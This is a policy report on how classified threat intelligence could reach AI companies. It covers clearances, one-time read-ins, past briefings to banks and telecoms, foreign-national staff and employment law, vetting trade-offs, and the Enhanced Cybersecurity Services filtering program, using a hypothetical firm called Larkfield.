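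Larkfield would also need its facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance* says that DCSA publishes no official processing time for these clearances, receives 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. The government can grant interim clearances before it finishes its checks, but these limit what the holder may see. In practice, a company that wants to use this route has to be in the clearance system before the warning comes.

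### What foreign investors change

The government must refuse a facility clearance if foreign ownership, control or influence would make a company's access inconsistent with the national interest. The worry is about an investor's power, even if the investor has never used it. A foreign shareholder who can appoint a director might learn secrets through that director, or get the company to cut its security budget.

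Companies applying for a clearance have to declare foreign holdings of 5% or more, as well as foreign directors, debts and sources of income. If the government sees a problem, it can ask for much more, such as the chart described in DCSA's *Companies in Mitigation Process*, which shows every American and foreign parent company and its affiliates, with the percentage that each owns. The government can then accept safeguards that depend on how much power the foreign investor has.

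| Foreign investor's position | Usual safeguard | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| A minority stake without the right to a board seat | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified matters | No special limit |
| A minority stake with a board seat | A security control agreement, under which cleared US citizens on the board oversee classified work | No special limit |
| Control of the company | A special security agreement, with stronger oversight of the same kind | Top Secret and compartmented information generally require an extra finding that access serves the national interest |
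| Control, but the investor gives up its voting rights | A proxy agreement or voting trust run by cleared US citizens | No special limit |

Foreign investors are common in the AI industry. SoftBank of Japan has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Neither controls the company it invested in, so under these rules their stakes would probably lead to safeguards rather than a refusal. But AI companies raise money often, and they also borrow and sell abroad. A company that passed one review may have to answer new questions after its next funding round.

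The rules are hardest on an AI company under foreign control. The National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program* describes the extra national-interest finding needed by companies that operate under a special security agreement, though the government exempts some owners from closely allied countries. A company that needs the finding and lacks it could work on Secret contracts but not see a Top Secret intercept about spies in its own network. The restriction is reasonable if the owner might pass the intercept to a foreign government, but if the owner is a harmless pension fund, it leaves the company less protected for little benefit.

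### Clearances without a contract

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a program for people who need classified information but don't work for the government or under a classified contract. The program is based on three executive orders that President Obama signed.

Executive Order 13549, from 2010, created a common system for state, local, tribal and private-sector staff. According to the recruiting-site article *Can You Get a Security Clearance Without a Job Offer?*, it normally limits their clearances to Secret, although an agency can make exceptions. Executive Order 13636, from 2013, required DHS to speed up clearances for staff at companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Executive Order 13691, from 2015, covered members of groups that share information about cyber threats. DHS was to develop "a more efficient means for granting clearances"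 to them, according to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*. Under that order's program, DHS also does much of the work that a contractor's own security officer would do, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

According to CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), candidates must have a need-to-know and either belong to a council or association that represents their industry or have a job protecting infrastructure. A federal official nominates the candidate, a senior official at the same agency approves the nomination, and the candidate then fills in a security questionnaire. CISA expected about 550 nominations a year, down from an earlier estimate of 660.

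An AI company could try to qualify through the council for the information technology industry. A federal law summarized in PolicyRisk's *Domestic Security* also requires DHS to open the application process to industry councils, information-sharing groups, infrastructure companies and anyone else the secretary selects. The secretary could therefore admit staff from AI companies without waiting for Congress. But they might not get priority, because the 2013 order puts the most vital infrastructure first and keeps commercial information technology products and consumer services off its list of that infrastructure.

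The program is small. In July 2024 about 7,800 people held clearances through DHS, 90% of them at the Secret level, according to the National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2024). That total includes police officers and other state and local officials, and DHS did not give a separate figure for company staff. DHS had also identified more than 750 people who no longer needed their clearances.

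DHS hasn't published a typical waiting time either. At a public meeting in July 2026, Richard Dejausserand, who directs the office responsible for the program's policy, called the clearance process "a hot mess". The National Archives' *Meeting Transcript* (2026) records his example of a Texas police lieutenant on a child exploitation task force, whose clearance had been pending for eight months. Companies have little say in fixing this, because nine of the 11 seats for outside members on the program's advisory committee were vacant. CISA also had no member on it. The delays aren't inevitable, since DHS had cut one backlog of state and local cases from 215 to fewer than 20 by mid-2024.

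People who are approved may still have trouble finding a room where they can read classified material. About 87 fusion centers, which are state and local offices for sharing intelligence, have such rooms, and DHS certifies the rooms at most of these centers. In January 2026, Dejausserand told a CIA official that these were Secret-level rooms and none was a SCIF, according to the National Archives' *Transcript* (2026). Larkfield's head of security could read the Secret tearline in one of them but not the original report. Lee Watson of the Forge Institute, which works with infrastructure companies in Arkansas, said access to secure rooms for discussions and video calls varied greatly outside the Washington area (National Archives' *State, Local, Tribal, Public Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Transcript* (2024)).

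### How a one-time read-in works

A one-time read-in gives a person access to particular classified information for a single briefing. The clearest legal basis is an emergency provision in Executive Order 13526. It allows an agency head or a designee to disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Under the rules, agencies must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and keep documents in government custody except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

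The provision covers reports that the originator has marked as needing its permission to share. The agency that discloses the information must promptly tell the originator what it disclosed. In an emergency, the FBI might therefore be able to brief Larkfield from the NSA's report without waiting for the NSA's consent. An FBI official would rarely want to do this, because the NSA might share less with the bureau afterward.

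It is unclear whether spying on an AI company would count as such an emergency. Foreign hackers about to copy a powerful model could plausibly threaten the homeland, but a foreign officer's friendly messages to an engineer would be a much weaker case. Another order, 12968, allows temporary access in exceptional circumstances while the government investigates an applicant. This provision suits someone about to start classified work better than an executive who needs to hear one secret.

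The person being briefed must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The standard agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. It still applies if the information leaks to the press, because leaked information stays classified. Notes that record classified information are classified too, so the person can't take them back to the office.

These restrictions affect what people can do as well as what they can say. Suppose the FBI tells Larkfield's head of security the three hostile internet addresses, which are still classified. The head of security can't type them into the company's search tool, because Larkfield's network isn't approved for classified information. Staff who already suspect an address should write that down before the briefing. Otherwise it may be hard to show later that the suspicion came from Larkfield's own logs and that they were free to discuss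 it.

### What the banks heard in 2013

The best documented read-in followed attacks on American banks. From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards flooded the websites of nearly 50 financial institutions with junk traffic, according to American Banker's *Banks face heightened cyber threat after U.S. bombs Iran*. Customers couldn't reach their accounts online, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks.

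In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank staff clearances that lasted one day. Bank security officers and others went to more than 40 FBI field offices to join a classified video conference on "who was behind the keyboards", according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2013). Richard McFeely, the FBI official in charge of cyber cases, would not tell reporters what the banks had heard or whether Iran was responsible, although US intelligence officials had already blamed Iran. The formal public accusation came in 2016, when the Justice Department charged seven Iranians.

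Some bankers learned the attackers' identity from the read-in about three years before the indictment. That could help a bank decide how long to keep paying for extra capacity, since a government may continue an attack long after a criminal gang would give up. But a bank's engineers can filter junk traffic without knowing who sent it.

The FBI and DHS sent out technical help separately. McFeely (2013) told a Senate committee in *Cybersecurity* that the agencies had released nearly 168,000 addresses of infected computers since October 2012. They sent the addresses in bulletins to more than 130 countries, which could then clean up or block the machines, and McFeely said this had made the attacks less effective. The agencies could share the addresses widely because the attacks had exposed them. An intruder hiding in an AI company's network exposes much less information that defenders can use.

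The briefing may have been most valuable for improving relations with the banks. McFeely told Reuters that the FBI had been "terrible" at keeping victims informed, and some companies had been reluctant to work with it. A bank that gets something from the FBI is more likely to hand over its logs. However, McFeely did not identify in either of his accounts a change that a bank made to its defenses because of the briefing.

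### What telecom executives heard in 2023 and 2024

In the fall of 2023, national security adviser Jake Sullivan called telecommunications and technology executives to a secret White House meeting. He told them Chinese hackers could shut down dozens of ports, power grids and other targets at will, and asked for the companies' help. Nobody in the room knew that a different Chinese group was already infiltrating the telecom companies' networks, according to To Vima's *How Chinese hackers graduated from clumsy corporate thieves to military weapons*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation.

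That group, Salt Typhoon, stayed in one company's wiretap system for about six months and in another's for about 18 months. Microsoft's researchers found the first clues when they saw suspicious data that led back to Verizon, AT&T and other networks, according to *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*, a New York Times report in West Hawaii Today. In the summer of 2024, US officials told some of the companies that they were victims.

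On November 22, 2024, Sullivan met telecom executives again, this time in the Situation Room. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Executives* (2024) says the purpose was to "share intelligence" and discuss the spying campaign. The chief executives of Verizon and AT&T attended. T-Mobile's chief executive, who had at first doubted that hackers had got into the company and then learned that they had, sent a deputy. The accounts don't say which executives already had clearances, so the meeting may not have required any read-ins.

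These meetings are a useful test of the claim that a briefing can help by changing a company's priorities, even if the executives can't explain why. Salt Typhoon used software flaws that the makers had already warned about but the companies hadn't fixed. In at least one case, it took over a powerful management account that didn't require a second proof of identity, and used it to reach more than 100,000 routers. The companies could have fixed both problems without secret intelligence, but they needed someone senior to treat the work as urgent and accept the consequences, which could include outages for customers. One participant in the 2024 meeting thought the only solution was "ripping out and replacing whole sections of the networks", which only top executives can approve.

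Fortune (2024) reported that on December 3, 11 days after the meeting, the government also published technical advice on encryption, monitoring and centralization. Engineers could follow it without knowing what was said in the Situation Room. It makes sense to use a classified briefing to persuade executives and an unclassified document to instruct their staff. Both would have been more useful if they had come before the hackers had spent a year or more in the networks.

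The 2023 meeting suggests that a general warning doesn't make a company find an intruder that nobody has told it about. The president's adviser told executives about a grave Chinese threat, yet some of their companies were still unaware of their intruders the next summer. However, that briefing concerned a different group and mostly different targets, so it doesn't show how the same executives would have responded to a warning about their own routers.

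### Giving an order without the reason

An executive who can't explain a threat to staff can still give them orders. How well this works depends on how much judgment the orders require. At Larkfield, the hackers were using a stolen password for Orrin Cooling's FarDesk software.

| Order after the briefing | Can staff carry it out without the reason? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every contractor's password and require a second proof of identity | Yes | The hackers may have created another way in since February |
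| Install all overdue software updates by Friday | Yes, if the executive insists | The hackers are using a stolen password, so the updates may not affect them |
| Turn off FarDesk | Yes, but Orrin and the data center's managers will ask why | The hackers learn that someone suspects FarDesk |
| Find out whether anyone has broken in | Only slowly | Staff don't know where to begin or when they have looked hard enough |

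A password reset is quick and looks routine, so it is a good order to give on the day of the briefing. But if the hackers have another way in, the reset may only warn them to use it. Larkfield has to search to be confident the hackers are gone, and its engineers will search badly if they don't know what to look for.

The head of security could narrow the search without revealing the secret. Suppose that six of Larkfield's 40 contractors, including Orrin, service equipment in the data center. The head of security orders staff to check those six first because they work closest to the model weights. That reason is true and would seem ordinary to an outsider. At half a day per contractor, staff would reach Orrin within three days, and in less than two on average. A random search of all 40 would take about ten days on average to reach him.

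The executive and the briefer should agree on the wording of such an order before the meeting ends, because the briefer knows which details would expose the source and the executive would have to guess. If the NSA would accept this order, it could probably also have approved an unclassified note recommending the same action. The briefing would still give the head of security a reason to insist when the engineers say they have more urgent work.

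Changing a budget is harder, because other people have to agree. Larkfield's head of security might want $20 million for better monitoring but be unable to tell the finance chief or the board why this year's request is so much larger than last year's. The finance chief and the board would have to take the threat on trust, much as America's allies did before the invasion of Ukraine. An agency could avoid this by briefing the finance chief as well. New equipment might still take months to install, so it would help more against the next intrusion than the current one.

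The choice of whom to brief therefore matters. The FBI mostly chose security staff at the banks, while the White House chose chief executives at the telecom companies. For Larkfield, one executive and one senior engineer would probably be better than two executives. The executive could immediately approve an expensive or disruptive measure. The engineer could ask the briefer how the hackers behave once inside a network, then design a search for that behavior that looks like ordinary maintenance and contains none of the classified addresses.

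## What happens when staff are foreign nationals or are themselves the subject of the intelligence?

Some of the people best placed to find an intruder at an AI company can't get a security clearance because they aren't US citizens. In other cases, the intelligence is about an employee. The agency then has to decide whether to name that person to the company, and the company has to respond to an accusation it can't examine.

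### How many AI researchers are foreign nationals?

No frontier AI company seems to publish the share of its staff who are not US citizens. The best available figures show where people studied, were born or live.

The most useful sample covers 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Among those working at US institutions, 31% took their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). So about 69% took their first degree abroad. But judging nationality by first degree counts an American who went to college in London as foreign and a Chinese citizen who went to college in California as American. It also counts people who have since become US citizens as foreign. If half of those with foreign first degrees had become citizens,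 and everyone with an American one was a citizen, about 35% of the group would be foreign nationals. If only a quarter had, about 52% would be. The sample is also seven years old and includes people at universities.

Country of birth is a poor guide to citizenship. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI startups. OpenAI is counted partly because of Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa but is a US citizen. The count covers only founders, not other staff.

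Other datasets track where people live or move. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States, regardless of nationality. It also finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. The European think tank interface tracked more than 1.6 million AI professionals and found fewer Chinese-trained and more Indian-trained people in the international workforce.

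LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that foreign nationals make up a "significant portion" of AI experts in America. The public evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

### Who can get a clearance

ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens. An immigrant who became a citizen last year can apply, but a permanent resident of 20 years can't. Other laws that affect AI companies classify people differently.

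| Status | Can get a clearance? | Does the company need a license to share export-controlled technology? | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing? | A "US person" under intelligence rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes, if approved | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident (green-card holder) | No | No | Yes, unless they fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible | Yes |
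| Refugee or person with asylum | No | No | Yes | Only after becoming a permanent resident |
| Worker on a temporary visa | No | Sometimes | Generally no | No |

The one narrow exception to the clearance rule is a limited access authorization. The government may grant one in "rare circumstances" when a specific government contract urgently needs a foreign national's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains that access goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. The company must first obtain an export license or an official ruling that the person may receive the information.

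This exception is almost useless for warnings about spying. Federal regulations in the eCFR exclude Top Secret material and all "intelligence information" from these authorizations, so a Canadian analyst at Larkfield who had an authorization for a Secret contract still couldn't read the Secret tearline about the hackers. The regulations also bar foreign nationals from the temporary access that citizens can get while the government vets them.

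The emergency provision that can support a one-time read-in is more promising, because it does not exclude foreigners. But an agency would probably use it for a foreign national only if nobody else at the company could do the job.

### How one uncleared analyst changes the work

Suppose Larkfield has six security analysts who take turns watching for alerts at night. Five are cleared and hear a classified briefing about the intrusion through FarDesk. The sixth is Canadian and can't attend. An uncleared American couldn't attend either, but could apply for a clearance before the next warning.

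| Part of the work | All six analysts briefed | Only five briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the search | The whole team meets in an accredited room | The sixth stays away, even if nobody else knows the login system as well |
| Writing a ticket | A short instruction is enough, because everyone knows its purpose | The instruction has to make sense to someone who hasn't heard the secret |
| Using the team's chat | Questions about the secret wait until the team is back in the room | The five also have to avoid giving hints when the sixth asks why the search matters |
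| Watching at night | Whoever is on duty can recognize an important alert | One night in six, the person on duty doesn't know which alert matters |

Even a team whose members are all cleared can't put the secret in a ticket or chat message, but its members can fill the gaps from memory. A team with both cleared and uncleared members needs written instructions that people can follow without knowing the secret, such as "Call the head of security about any unusual contractor login."

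If Larkfield were a cleared contractor and someone typed a classified address into a ticket, Larkfield would have to open an inquiry immediately and report any confirmed compromise to the government. It would also need a scale of disciplinary penalties for such errors. An analyst worried about these consequences may tell a colleague too little.

Mixed teams are probably common. If one employee in five were a foreign national and Larkfield picked its six analysts at random, the chance that all six were citizens would be only about 26%. Real security teams may have a higher share of citizens, because companies recruit many security staff from US intelligence agencies. But a search for an intruder also needs the engineers who run the training systems, and they are less likely to come from government.

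Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, expects the cleared group at AI companies to stay small and include only citizens. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues that spreading sensitive information widely through companies with foreign staff is "not realistic or appropriate", and recommends using tearlines and lowering the information's classification after a set time. An unclassified note naming the contractor and FarDesk would help Larkfield more than a seventh cleared analyst, because all six analysts could use it.

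### Can a company reserve the work for citizens?

Larkfield might want to hire only citizens for its security team, so that the FBI could brief everyone. But Section 1324b of the U.S. Code (2020), part of immigration law, generally bars employers from using citizenship status to decide whom to hire, recruit or fire. It protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Employers may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or when the attorney general finds it essential for doing business with a government agency.

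If a classified contract required cleared analysts, Larkfield could therefore hire only citizens for those jobs. But if it only hoped that the FBI would brief its analysts one day, the exception probably wouldn't apply. A company without classified work usually can't get clearances, and it also can't lawfully reserve jobs for citizens to prepare for getting them.

Larkfield could refuse to hire people who need visa sponsorship. Employers are allowed to prefer citizens over these applicants, according to Justice Department slides published by Upwardly Global (2025). The policy would still leave the jobs open to permanent residents, who can't get clearances either.

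Companies sometimes think export law gives them wider permission to favor citizens in hiring. The law firm Covington (2024) explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export and may require a license. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns employers not to reserve jobs for citizens on this ground. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum can work with controlled technology without a license.

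These rules can change quickly for a particular company. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department letter required a license to release Anthropic's models to foreign persons, even within the United States. Anthropic restored access to the models on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign staff.

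Assigning tasks within an existing team is easier to defend. Section 1324b covers hiring, recruitment and firing but doesn't mention assignments, so Larkfield can ask the five briefed analysts to plan the search. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars national-origin discrimination in working conditions too, with an exception for jobs that carry official security requirements. Larkfield can therefore leave out the Canadian for lack of a clearance, but it can't leave out a cleared American because the analyst's parents came from China.

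A company also should not respond to a warning by searching its hiring files for nationalities. The Justice Department tells employers to use work-authorization forms only to verify permission to work. Its *Information for Employers About Citizenship Status Discrimination* also advises against asking applicants about citizenship unless a legal requirement makes the answer necessary.

### When the intelligence is about an employee

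In the earlier example, the NSA intercepted a message naming an engineer on an AI company's training team as a promising contact. If the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident, the NSA's report would usually say "a US person" instead of the engineer's name. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies share information about US persons only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The FBI can ask for the name if it needs the name to understand the intelligence or investigate a crime. The FBI would then need separate authority to give the name to the employer, and the Privacy Act restricts what agencies may disclose from their files on citizens and permanent residents.

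These rules protect people from having the government pass rumors about them to their employers. Hersman wants similar protection in any new center for sharing information about AI threats, and suggests the National Counterterrorism Center's safeguards as a model. An engineer on a temporary visa has fewer of the existing protections, so an agency may find it easier to name that engineer than an American under the same suspicion. If this happened often, companies would receive more names of foreign workers than the threat justified.

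Removing the name protects the engineer's privacy, but it can also harm colleagues. Suppose the FBI tells the company only that Country X has a contact on its 40-person training team, and eight of its members come from Country X. Managers will probably suspect those eight. At least seven of them are innocent, and all eight are if the contact is someone else.

Naming the engineer also carries risks. If the company suspends the engineer at once, the engineer may delete messages or leave the country. If FBI agents direct the company's search of the engineer's files, a court may treat it as a government search that needed a warrant. Prosecutors may be unable to use the intercept at trial without exposing its source, so they often need evidence from the company's systems.

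The case against the OpenAI engineer shows how useful such evidence can be. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company's staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room, and concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI could give investigators all of this evidence without anyone declassifying a report. The FBI made the arrest nine days after staff found the recorder.

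Most American employers can suspend or dismiss an engineer over an unexplained FBI tip without giving a reason, provided the real reason isn't an unlawful one such as national origin. But the tip gives the company little evidence to justify its decision. If the engineer sued for discrimination, the company might be unable to describe the tip in its defense, and it might not know whether the FBI's source was an intercepted order or a rival's gossip.

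A safer option would be for the company to review the whole training team's downloads and outside logins, under rules that already apply to everyone with access to the models. Reviewing 40 people at half a day each would take 20 working days of staff time, but it wouldn't single out the engineer or reveal to a foreign service whom the company suspected. The company could also remove access that nobody on the team currently needs. It should first ask the FBI whether even these steps could harm an investigation, and whether the bureau will tell it if the suspicion proves false. Agencies also need an alternative contact at each company, because the suspect might be the head of security.

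If the review finds nothing, the company still has to decide whether to trust the engineer. A manager might quietly keep the engineer away from important projects for years. When the government denies someone a clearance, it generally has to explain why, as far as secrecy allows, and offer an appeal. The engineer would get no explanation or appeal, and might never learn about the tip.

### What the China Initiative did to people

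The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows that suspicion can harm people even when they can defend themselves in court. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after his arrest in 2020. A judge acquitted him in 2021, and the university later offered to take him back.

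The program also pursued real spies. In 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets. But the program's record is still good evidence that investigators could mistake undisclosed academic ties for something worse. An AI company acting on a secret tip would be more likely to make such mistakes, because no judge would test the evidence.

The harm extended beyond the defendants. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. The figure doesn't show how many of them the government investigated. But people who expect unfair treatment have good reason not to report a strange approach from a foreign official, and a company's security team needs those reports.

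### Should companies vet foreign staff more closely?

Supporters of tighter vetting argue that the threat has grown and that foreign governments can pressure people through relatives at home. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, says that foreign spies are targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. A company would be careless to ignore an applicant's undisclosed ties to a foreign military for fear of seeming prejudiced. Ding's dealings with Chinese companies would have been worth investigating whatever Ding's nationality. Government help would also be useful, since companies can't check foreign records as well as an intelligence agency can. A June 2026 presidential memorandum included personnel vetting among the subjects for new partnerships.

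Critics object to using nationality as a shortcut. The same investigation found threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accused OpenAI engineer was a Saudi national with a green card who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had previously worked at Meta. Extra checks on Chinese staff or temporary visa holders would not have covered this engineer. Checks based on citizenship would also miss American spies such as Robert Hanssen, a U.S.-born FBI agent with access to closely guarded secrets who spied for Moscow on and off for two decades.

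Suppose a company employs 3,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign nationals, and one of the citizens and three of the foreign nationals are spies. A foreign national at this company is then nine times as likely as a citizen to be a spy.

| Whom the company investigates | Spies it investigates, on average | Innocent people it investigates |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign nationals | 3 | 997 |
| Anyone with suspicious downloads | 3 | About 40 |
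| Only foreign nationals with suspicious downloads | 2.25 | About 10 |

The table assumes that the download check catches three-quarters of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Even with such a large difference in risk, checking downloads finds as many spies as investigating all foreign nationals, while putting about one twenty-fifth as many innocent people under suspicion. Adding nationality to the check would further reduce false alarms, but the company would miss more spies, and employees would soon notice who was under investigation.

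It is less clear how many researchers leave because of suspicion. Of 100 Chinese-educated researchers at US institutions in the 2019 conference sample, 87 were still at US institutions in late 2025, and only ten had gone to work in China. That is a high retention rate, given that the China Initiative ran for much of the period. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies that US agencies later accused of distilling American models. A few departures can matter a great deal, although Sheehan and Zhuang stress that people return for varied and often personal reasons.

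The sample also excludes people who never came. Stanford HAI reports a sharp fall in arrivals, which is more worrying, but visa rules and better jobs elsewhere may explain much of it. FAS's *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* makes the related argument that if the government denies a research grant for a good idea on security grounds, the researcher still has the idea and may look for money from a rival government.

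Supporters and critics of tighter vetting could both accept closer checks based on a person's access and conduct. Khawam and Schnabel favor vetting based on risk so that companies can keep recruiting abroad. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told C4ISRNET that automated tools can help find patterns of concern, but human analysts have to judge context and intent. A company could apply the strictest checks to everyone who can copy model weights, including citizens and executives.

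Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has proposed an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers, whom she called a "national strategic asset". Permanent residents usually must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship. A shorter wait would let more of a company's best engineers seek clearances, but investigators would still examine their foreign ties, and the clearance would still take months.

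## Can secret indicators protect a company without being shown to it?

A company whose defenders can't get clearances could benefit from classified indicators if an outside firm with cleared staff used them on its behalf. The US government set up such an arrangement in 2011 and later named it Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS). Early evaluations found that it added little to what large companies could already do, and it may no longer include any classified indicators. Even at its best, it would detect only some of the methods that spies use to steal from AI companies.

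### How the filtering works

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* (2013) describes the process. DHS analysts collect indicators from other agencies, private firms and foreign partners. They test these for false alarms and send them over a secure channel to an accredited provider, usually a telecommunications company. The indicators can be as sensitive as Top Secret compartmented information, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). The provider's cleared staff turn each indicator into an automated rule and load it onto secured equipment that checks the customer's traffic. The customer signs an ordinary commercial contract with the provider and doesn't receive the indicators.

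CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021) lists three services.

| Service | What the provider does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DNS sinkholing | When a customer's computer looks up the internet address of a hostile domain name, the provider sends back the address of a harmless server | Malicious software on the computer can't reach the hackers who control it |
| Email filtering | Scans incoming mail for hostile attachments and links | The message may never reach the employee |
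| Netflow analysis | Checks records of which addresses connected, when, and how much data passed between them | The customer gets an alert, but the connection continues |

The provider tells the customer about a match as far as their contract and "any applicable security requirements" allow. *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, a sales page from the provider Lumen, promises real-time notifications and weekly reports. CISA's *Detection and Prevention* describes ECS as "not a threat feed". Customers can therefore learn that the provider blocked something, but the provider may have to withhold the reason.

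If the customer agrees, the provider also reports matches to DHS. Under the 2013 rules, it gives only the time, the indicator and the customer's industry, not the customer's name. DHS may pass performance figures to other agencies, including the NSA. Nextgov's *DHS-Supported Scans of Private Networks Prompt Suspicions of Domestic Surveillance* (2016) reports that details of malicious attachments may also go back to the government. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, distrusted the arrangement because some providers had worked closely with the NSA. DHS replied that it had no access to customers' traffic.

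### What the evaluations found

ECS grew out of the Pentagon's 2011 trial. That June, AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink were using NSA data to filter traffic for 15 defense contractors, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011). DHS began handling relations with the providers in early 2012, and the government made the program permanent that May. Executive Order 13636 opened it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors in February 2013, and DHS extended it to companies of all sizes in June 2015. After that, an AI company could have joined without a classified contract or a government sponsor.

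The Carnegie Mellon study also found that participants in the trial detected 52 incidents, only two of them through the NSA data, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). This count leaves out any intrusions that nobody detected, and the two could have been the most serious of the 52. But it is a poor result for a program whose main attraction was secret data. By October 2012, five of the first 17 companies had left, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012).

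The inspector general's 2014 review found that the program was still small, with 40 participants in May. In March, it had covered only three sectors (defense, energy and communications) and had two working providers. Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security. Vetting one of them could take eight months.

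DHS was sending the providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, or at most about 180 a week. One provider said that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS couldn't check this because it couldn't tell which indicators were unique to ECS. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of the information was available elsewhere.

Evidence on delays is also thin. DHS analysts had to review every indicator by hand, although in May 2014 they got a system for managing classified ones. An unnamed user quoted in a DHS fact sheet said indicators often arrived the day a report came out or the next day. DHS presumably chose a satisfied user, and that delay excludes the time an agency took to write the report.

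The government may have better threat data than ECS delivered. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center tells contractors the data in a separate sharing program is up to 95% unique compared with commercial sources. This is a best-case figure from an organization that is recruiting members, and a unique indicator can still be useless. But if the figure is even roughly right, ECS fell short partly because of which indicators agencies were willing to put into it.

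### What is left in December 2026

It is unclear whether ECS still runs. CISA has archived its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, which is about the 2013 privacy assessment, with a warning that archived material may be outdated. That doesn't show that the program ended, and Lumen's undated page still offers the service. Better evidence comes from the inspectors general, who reported CISA's decision to stop using classified indicators at the end of 2023. The decision very probably covered ECS, which CISA had called in 2021 the only commercial service that used sensitive and classified threat information. If so, any remaining service filters traffic with unclassified indicators, much as ordinary security products do.

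CISA doesn't appear to have replaced the classified part. Its *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025) describes a program of commercial security services and does not mention classified indicators. The program targets energy, water, communications, healthcare and transportation, so most AI companies would not be priorities. CISA has since proposed cutting back its work on shared services, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

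Defense contractors can also use the NSA's free protective DNS, which stops their computers from connecting to malicious domains. Only companies with a defense contract or access to non-public defense information qualify, so an AI company that sells to the military could sign up. In a trial, the service examined over 4 billion lookups and blocked suspicious ones more than 13 million times, or about once in 300, according to Security Magazine. The number of blocks doesn't measure how many intrusions it stopped, because one infected computer can try the same domain thousands of times. By May 2024, more than 1,000 partners had signed up for the NSA center that runs this and other services.

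The NSA says foreign signals intelligence informs the center's work. But the inspectors general found that the Defense Department gave companies no classified indicators in 2023 or 2024, so the NSA has probably declassified any domains it adds to the filter. This may be a better approach than ECS. A domain name is often safe to release if nothing with it explains who uses it or how the NSA found it. The provider then doesn't need cleared staff or secured equipment.

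### What the filter would catch at an AI company

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider usually can't recognize a malicious download or read a stolen file as it leaves. It can still check domain lookups and the IP addresses at each end of a connection against the secret indicators. But malware can avoid the domain check by connecting directly to an IP address or by sending an encrypted lookup to a different DNS service. Email filtering works only if the company routes its mail through the provider in a form the provider can read.

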